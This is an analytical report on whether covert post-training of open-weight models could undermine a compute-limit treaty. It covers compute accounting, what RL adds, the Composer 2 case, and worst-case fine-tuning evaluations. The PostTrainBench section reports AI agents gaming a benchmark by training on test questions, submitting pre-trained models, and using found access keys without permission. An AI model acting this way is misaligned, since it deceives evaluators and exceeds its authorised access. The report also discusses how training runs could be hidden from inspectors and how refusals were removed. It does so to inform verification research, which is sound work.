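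This is a problem for compute accounting, one of the main methods that Scher and Thiergart discuss. The operator of a data center records what its chips do, and inspectors verify the records, for example by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. An RL run of 10^23 FLOP takes between 140,000 and 560,000 chip-hours, or about 0.03 to 0.1 percent of what the New Carlisle site provides in a month. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for roughly 99.9 percent or more of the site's chip-hours. To rule out a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilization in the same month, they could leave almost 16 percent unaccounted for.

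Limits on the connections between chips could also fail to prevent covert post-training. Scher and Thiergart consider one such limit promising, which is to divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. But a group of 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP of RL by itself in six weeks to six months.

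## How much ability post-training adds for its compute

A training run of 10^23 FLOP may be small enough to hide, but it threatens a treaty only if it makes a model much better at something that matters. The evidence on whether it can is uneven, because developers often publish a model's scores before and after post-training but rarely the compute they used. The most informative recent case used far more than 10^23 FLOP.

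### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a technique brings. If a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then improves it, and an unimproved model of the same kind would need compute *C′* to perform as well, then:

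compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Suppose that the earlier example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 40 percent on a test. Fine-tuning with 1 percent as much compute raises the score to 60 percent, which would otherwise take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain is then 5. The larger pretraining run would take an extra 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, 400 times as much as the fine-tuning. It would also be far above the general cap in MIRI's draft, while the fine-tuning would be below the post-training cap.

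The figure applies only to what the test measures. More pretraining tends to improve a model at almost everything, while fine-tuning often helps with one kind of task. A model with a gain of 5 on one test is therefore not as useful overall as a model trained with five times the compute. This may not be very reassuring for a treaty, since a state might want only one dangerous ability.

### Early estimates

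Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results for 14 techniques, looking for cases in which an improved model had beaten a larger, unimproved one. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Its gain on those questions was therefore more than 20, while the fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent of the compute of pretraining.

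Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of pretraining and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Some of the techniques are only prompting methods, such as asking a model to reason step by step, but several involve training:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
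| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning a model to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
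| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

For the example model, MIRI's post-training cap is about 3 percent of pretraining, so only the last technique would exceed it.

The large figure for InstructGPT mostly reflects how poorly pretraining teaches models to follow instructions. It doesn't mean that 0.31 percent more compute made the model thousands of times more capable. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the full set was informative. They left out the cost of labor, and they could not say how the gains change as models grow or how much several techniques add when combined.

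These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models in the survey had received little or no post-training, so the first attempts at it brought large improvements. The leading open-weight models of 2026 already follow instructions and use tools on release. A state that starts from one of these models can't get the same gains again, and needs to know how much more ability further post-training could add.

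### Reasoning models

RL added a good deal more ability. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1, which had been trained with RL to reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent.

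The article estimates that this reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. It argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed performance. But OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute, and the authors acknowledge they can't be certain o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the improvement also comes from the extra inference o1 uses on each question.

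DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner comparison because its base model is known. DeepSeek trained it with RL, starting from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained weights. Over 8,000 steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 10 to 71 percent. Pretraining used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to Epoch AI the RL used about a fifth as much, or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

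R1-Zero's post-training compute is six times MIRI's post-training cap. At the 5 to 20 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the run would occupy about 100 to 400 H100s for a year. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a cluster at the lower end would be hard to find, and one at the upper end might or might not be found. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a run small enough to possibly stay hidden can greatly improve a model's performance in one field. That field was mathematics, where a computer can easily check final answers, and RL may work less well for tasks that are harder to score.

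The same evidence supports MIRI's choice of a separate and much lower limit for post-training. A rule that added pre-training and post-training compute would count R1-Zero as having 20 percent more training than DeepSeek-V3, which greatly understates the difference in ability.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. At first it didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this became known only after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2. Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had an authorized commercial arrangement and had added continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training".

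Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company further trained Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code. Most of the compute for this stage was used on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with more material at once. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on examples of coding tasks.

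Cursor then trained the model with RL on a large set of software tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The model worked in simulated copies of Cursor's own product, with the same tools that customers' models use. Cursor scored each rollout on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. It updated all of the model's weights instead of training a low-rank add-on.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
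|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of real bugs from public software projects, Composer 2 scores less than one point above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, the gain is 25 points, but Cursor wrote that test and ran it in the same software environment it had used for RL. However, CursorBench draws on the private work of Cursor's engineers, so the answers are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's training data. Its tasks are also larger, with a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests.

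Synopticon Research also cites a test on tasks for the web framework Next.js, in which Kimi K2.5 scored 19 percent and Composer 2 scored 76 percent. Cursor's training evidently made the model much better at some kinds of programming that the standard tests measure poorly. The improvement made Composer 2 competitive with the best closed models of the time. On CursorBench, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2 percent) and slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9 percent).

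The model was also narrow by design. According to The Decoder, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model only on code and that it wouldn't help with taxes or write poems.

Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, in May 2026. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights but used 25 times as many machine-generated tasks. During RL the model began to solve most of the existing problems, which left it little to learn from, so Cursor had to keep making harder ones. More compute alone would not have been enough. A covert project would face the same difficulty, and might find good tasks much harder to produce in fields less convenient than programming.

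Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on an index of coding tests by an outside company, Artificial Analysis, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each at its highest reasoning setting.

### An estimate of Cursor's compute

Cursor has not published how many FLOP or tokens it used, but it has disclosed what share of the compute came from the base model. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, who wrote in March that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 and that the rest came from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the company put additional training and RL at 85 percent of the compute budget for Composer 2.5.

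These shares allow a rough estimate of the compute Cursor added. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, the model from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb for training compute, the base took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, Cursor added about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it was 15 percent of the total for Composer 2.5, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

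Cursor's further training therefore appears to exceed MIRI's post-training cap by a factor of about 90 for Composer 2 and 170 for Composer 2.5. It even exceeds the draft's general cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Robinson may have been comparing costs or chip-hours rather than FLOP, and chips perform fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining, so Cursor's total in FLOP could be smaller. It could also be larger, because 15.5 trillion tokens is a minimum. According to Synopticon Research, Moonshot pretrained K2 further to produce K2.5. Even if the figure for Composer 2 is three times too high, Cursor would still have used 30 times the cap.

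A state that wanted to repeat the project in secret would need about 1,400 to 5,800 H100s for a year if all 9 × 10^24 FLOP were RL at 5 to 20 percent utilization. It would need fewer if much of the compute went to continued pretraining. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a single site near the top of that range, but the state could divide the work among several sites. Cursor generated its rollouts in separate clusters in the United States and Europe, and after each training step it sent them only the changes to the weights, compressed to a few gigabytes.

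Composer 2 is thus strong evidence that a company can turn a permitted base model into one of the best in a particular field, but much weaker evidence that a state could do so within 10^23 FLOP. Cursor was trying to build the best product it could and had no reason to stop at the cap. A smaller run might have achieved much of the improvement. Cursor reports that the model's errors in predicting Cursor's code fell log-linearly during continued pretraining, which suggests that each tenfold increase in training brought a similar reduction. In an experiment with a smaller model, lower prediction error also led to better results after RL. If the same pattern held throughout, the first 10^23 FLOP improved the model far more than an average 10^23 later on, but Cursor has published no coding scores for a run of that size.

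### What a few hours of training can improve

At the other extreme, some post-training takes almost no compute. In July 2026 vineeth98, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described a contest to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score 57 percent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, as quickly as possible. Contestants use low-rank adaptation on a single chip. Within three days the record fell from nearly 12 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. Even an H100 running at full speed would perform only about 10^17 FLOP in that time, a millionth of the post-training cap. However, school arithmetic is not a dangerous ability, and the contest rewards speed rather than a high score.

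*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents post-train four small models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In each project, an agent gets one pretrained model, one test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on a single H100. The agent has to find or make its own training data, write the code and choose the method. A full evaluation pairs each of the four models with each of seven tests, making 28 projects. Renting the chip costs up to about $30 per project.

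An H100 can perform at most about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in ten hours with 16-bit numbers, or 1/2,500 of the post-training cap. The same training on a model with 20 times as many active parameters would take less than 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft requires a report.

The scores below are averages over the four models. The third column is for an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6, the best in March 2026, and the fourth is for a system from November. The last column is for the versions that the models' own developers post-trained and released.

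| Test | Pretrained model | Pretrained model with solved examples in the prompt | Best agent, March | System from November | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
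| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

In March, the only large gain was in calling software functions, where a model must write a request in exactly the right format. On the other tests, training helped little more than putting a few solved examples in the prompt did. Much of what the models learned was probably how to present an answer. On the science questions, for instance, the pretrained models scored well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, and the best agent raised them only to about that level.

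The November results are harder to dismiss because scores for arithmetic and short programs are nearly twice those achieved with solved examples, with the same hardware and time limit. Scores for contest mathematics and graduate-level science improved much less. Post-training with little compute is therefore good at teaching a small model a well-defined skill, but so far much less good at making it reason through difficult problems. The developers' versions reason through such problems better, but Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours.

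The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the developers, because they want one model that does everything reasonably well, while each agent trains a separate specialist for each test. A state seeking one forbidden ability would also train a specialist.

### AI agents that post-train other models

PostTrainBench also measures how much of this work still needs human experts. Its overall score is an average weighted toward the tests on which the developers' own post-training brought smaller gains. The models score 7.5 percent before post-training, and the developers' post-trained versions score 51.1 percent. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, reached only 9.9 percent, and the best agent in March 2026 reached 23.2 percent.

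By November the best general-purpose agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 36.2 percent, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). The paper's own system scored 39.0 percent with a weaker model, GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7 percent with an ordinary coding agent. The system selects promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training process at a time to isolate the effect of each change.

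Better software around the model can make an even larger difference. In March, an agent using GLM-4.7 failed to improve the small models. With ANDES, a tool that helps an agent create training data, the same model scored 33.4. Other researchers are trying to train the agents themselves to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a method for producing large numbers of practice tasks for this purpose.

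Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a model that its developer had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An AI judge looks for such violations and, when it finds one, replaces the agent's score with that of the untrained model, but any cheating it misses would inflate the results.

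The main consequence for a treaty is that secret post-training may come to need fewer specialists, which would leave fewer people who could report it. GLM 5.3, a successor to the model behind the November system, is open-weight, so a state could run such an agent on its own computers without any foreign company noticing. However, the tests don't show that an agent could manage a project like Cursor's. They involve small models on a single chip, whereas Cursor had to write its own low-level code to make training efficient and had to coordinate hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments.

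## Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Post-training can raise a model's score by eliciting an ability, so that the model does reliably what it could already do occasionally, or by teaching it something it couldn't do at all. Composer 2's 25-point gain on CursorBench could have come from either.

Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones determines how much inspectors could learn by testing a permitted base model. If it only brings out existing abilities, the base model limits what a cheating state can get from it, and inspectors could measure that limit before anyone cheats. If it creates new ones, a model could fail every test of a dangerous ability and still acquire it after a few months of training on hidden chips. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly with evidence from reinforcement learning on problems whose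 answers a program can check.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy (pass@1) has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4 percent chance of solving each one at least once (its pass@100), while the trained model solves only the first, for an average pass@100 of 50 percent. RL has made this model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

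This outcome is likely because RL mostly strengthens solutions that the model already finds. The trainer judges each rollout against its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then solved more as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter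 base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. They found the same pattern on programming and visual problems.

A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On a test of school arithmetic, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

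Smaller studies also suggest that RL brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the arithmetic problems it examined that the model had got right only after RL. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked at problems that only the RL-trained models had solved. AI readers compared the trained and base models' solutions and found a new reasoning step in 46 percent of the trained models' solutions and 50 percent of the base models' failed ones.

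In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a model knew before RL. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles in an invented arithmetic by working forward from the starting value, backward from the result, or both, then used RL on harder puzzles. Models that knew only one strategy leveled off at about 50 or 60 percent. A model that knew both learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent. No new strategy appeared in any run, yet the improvement was large, so RL could be very useful to a state even if it only brings out existing abilities.

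### ProRL and longer training

Nvidia researchers argued in their 2025 paper on ProRL that RL does expand what a model can do if it runs long enough and covers fields in which the base model is weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then compared the model with its base, using up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. The results varied widely from one kind of puzzle to another:

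| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest *k* | Base, largest *k* | ProRL, largest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Boxnet is the strongest evidence for ProRL, because the gap remained after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could solve parts of such puzzles but rarely combined them correctly.

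They also ran both models on 3,404 questions from standard tests, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. The base model also solved 98 percent of the questions that ProRL solved.

ProRL's gains stopped after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got the same model to improve again by raising rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. The plateau evidently came from the training method, so inspectors couldn't assume that a model has reached its limit when one training run levels off.

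### Evidence that RL can teach

A fall in pass@k at large *k* can hide real learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem solved in one of eight rollouts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that the model fails other problems it could solve before. They found that during ordinary RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number of others. Their own method, which concentrates training on problems the model has rarely or never solved, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent. That is only three more problems out of 30, and scores on three other tests barely changed.

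Outside help makes a bigger difference. Cai and colleagues gave five 7- or 8-billion-parameter models 20 worked solutions from a stronger model in each of three rounds, and followed each round with RL. Pass@256, averaged over three mathematics tests, rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Partial credit can also help RL get started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned a type of task it had never solved in repeated attempts. The researchers first rewarded it for each test its answer passed, then only for complete success. For about 450 steps, it solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. Then it suddenly found the key strategy and solved nearly all of them.

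How much RL can add also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL expanded the range of logic puzzles that models with 7 and 32 billion parameters could solve. Such puzzles are probably rarer than mathematics and code in pretraining data. Many dangerous abilities may also be rare there. If so, the results from mathematics would understate what RL can add.

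Several studies test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did much better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. At 4 billion parameters, the scores were 69 percent and 40 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on separate skills gave little or no improvement on tasks that chain different skills together, while RL on the combined tasks clearly helped. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model must have the component skills before RL can teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy mostly stayed near zero on mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy. RL can therefore teach a model to combine known skills to do tasks the base model could rarely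 or never do, but the evidence that it invents strategies is much weaker.

There are few results for AI agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of search, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. They regard this as an expansion of ability, but the gap is only four questions, and more attempts might have closed it.

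During the RL training of Cursor's Composer 2, a far larger model, both its average score and its best-of-*K* score, which counts only the best of *K* attempts, rose on held-out programming tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL widened the range of problems the model could solve and made it succeed more often. How far this conflicts with Yue and colleagues' findings depends on *K*, which Cursor's discussion of the result doesn't give. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

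### An ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts

Suppose a base model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, and a post-trained version succeeds half the time. By the standard of pass@k, training has taught the model nothing, because the base model would also succeed given enough attempts, but anyone who used both models would say that only the second could do the task. Graph coloring in the ProRL comparison comes close to this case. The base model needed more than 1,000 attempts on most puzzles, while the ProRL model solved 88 percent on the first try.

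Whether post-training matters to a treaty depends largely on how easily a state can recognize a success. If a program can check each attempt, the state can run the base model until an attempt succeeds. With the 40-billion-parameter model from earlier examples and 10,000 tokens per attempt, 10,000 attempts take 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 11 to 44 hours on one H100 at 5 to 20 percent utilization, and all of it is inference, which the treaty allows. Post-training would cut the compute 5,000-fold, but a state that needed only a few successes could get them from the base model without breaking the treaty.

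If only an expert can judge the attempts, the base model is nearly useless. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 of its answers would take almost 1,700 hours, while finding a success from the trained model would take about 20 minutes. The difference is even greater if each check requires a laboratory experiment, or if a failed attempt alerts the victim, as it might in a cyberattack. In these cases, training that only brings out existing abilities still creates a danger that didn't exist in practice. Relatedly, Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

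However, the state would also find such training harder, because RL needs a score for every rollout. Even with automatic scoring, training is difficult when successes are rare. If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. With groups of 512, as in BroRL, about one in 20 does. The state could also first fine-tune the model on examples written by experts or by a stronger model, which would make successes common enough for RL to work.

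### What a test of the base model could tell inspectors

For ordinary RL on short problems with checkable answers, in models with up to about 32 billion parameters, the base model's score at large *k* is a good guide to what training will achieve. Training can exceed this estimate, because nearly every large comparison found a few exceptions and a state can choose a better method than ordinary RL. Inspectors should therefore treat a rare success by the base model as a warning that post-training might make the ability reliable, and should be cautious about treating a failure as reassurance.

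Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. If an ability appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of that size would miss it 44 percent of the time. Ruling it out at the same confidence would take about 30,000 attempts, which is practical with automatic checks but not with expert judges.

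The evidence has a bigger gap for long agentic tasks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has a chance of about 5 in 10^23 of finishing, so no feasible number of attempts would reveal the ability. If training raises reliability to 99.9 percent per step, the model finishes 37 percent of the time without learning any new kind of step. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a test of whole tasks could still badly underestimate what elicitation can do. Neither the two-step searches of Zhai and colleagues nor Cursor's best-of-K result shows how large this effect is.

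RL is also poorly suited to adding missing knowledge, because it penalizes wrong answers without supplying the right ones. With 2,048 attempts per question on a test of obscure facts, the first version of ProRL found 18.0 percent of the answers, while its base model found 23.3 percent. But a treaty's definition of post-training also covers continued pretraining and fine-tuning on text, which can supply facts directly, including any that a developer had removed. Distillation can also pass on ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly and consistently beat its base model as the number of attempts per question rose. A state with the right documents or a stronger model to distill from can therefore give a model abilities that its base model would not show in any number of attempts.

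## Tests of whether further training makes an open model dangerous

A base model's scores can understate what it could do after further training, so some evaluators do the training themselves. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, they post-train a model as a capable adversary would, then check whether it has crossed a threshold for danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

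A state that cheated on a compute treaty would do much the same thing as these evaluators, so their tests are the most direct evidence of what it could gain.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in this way before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then trained gpt-oss-120b as such an adversary might, using OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods.

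Wallace and colleagues set their danger threshold at the level that OpenAI calls High. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for such work, so the researchers compared the scores with those of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should also be below High.

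Removing the model's refusals was easy. After a stage of RL it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities.

Training for biology raised the model's scores on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it became more capable. On OpenAI's own four tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

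Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The model's slight gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving the model, none of which added more than four percentage points.

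The researchers attribute most of the failures to weak general skills rather than a lack of cyber knowledge. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Extra training in hacking does little for a model with those problems, but it might do much more for a later model that can already carry out long tasks.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The fine-tuned version was generally the best in biology, leading DeepSeek-R1 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. On most tests, however, at least one other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability already available to everyone but would not significantly advance it. The conclusion contributed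 to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could get from them. If so, gpt-oss's rivals were more dangerous than their scores suggested, which supports the decision to release it. The underestimate is more worrying for a treaty, which has to deal with the worst case for every model in circulation.

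The study also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks and probably the most important of the three for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from High in this area and that a modest amount of fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading open-weight models for their governments. They concentrate on cyberattacks and often express the result as a lag, meaning how much earlier closed models with similar scores came out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's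 GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar figures for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June:

| Tests | Closed model with scores similar to GLM-5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, individual cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
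| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry uses a different index, so the figures don't show that the lag has grown since June.

A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of a Moonshot model in July. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious result is running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

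There is much less evidence on biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer and in how much detail, not whether its answers were right. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. CAISI's general science results are consistent with this. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 77 for o1 and 96 for the best closed model. A few months is therefore a plausible estimate for biology too, but good scores on science questions don't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

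These government tests also provide little evidence of what further training could add. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and says it probably slightly underestimated their abilities. Refusals were a minor obstacle, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Neither institute trained the model further for cyberattacks, as a state might.

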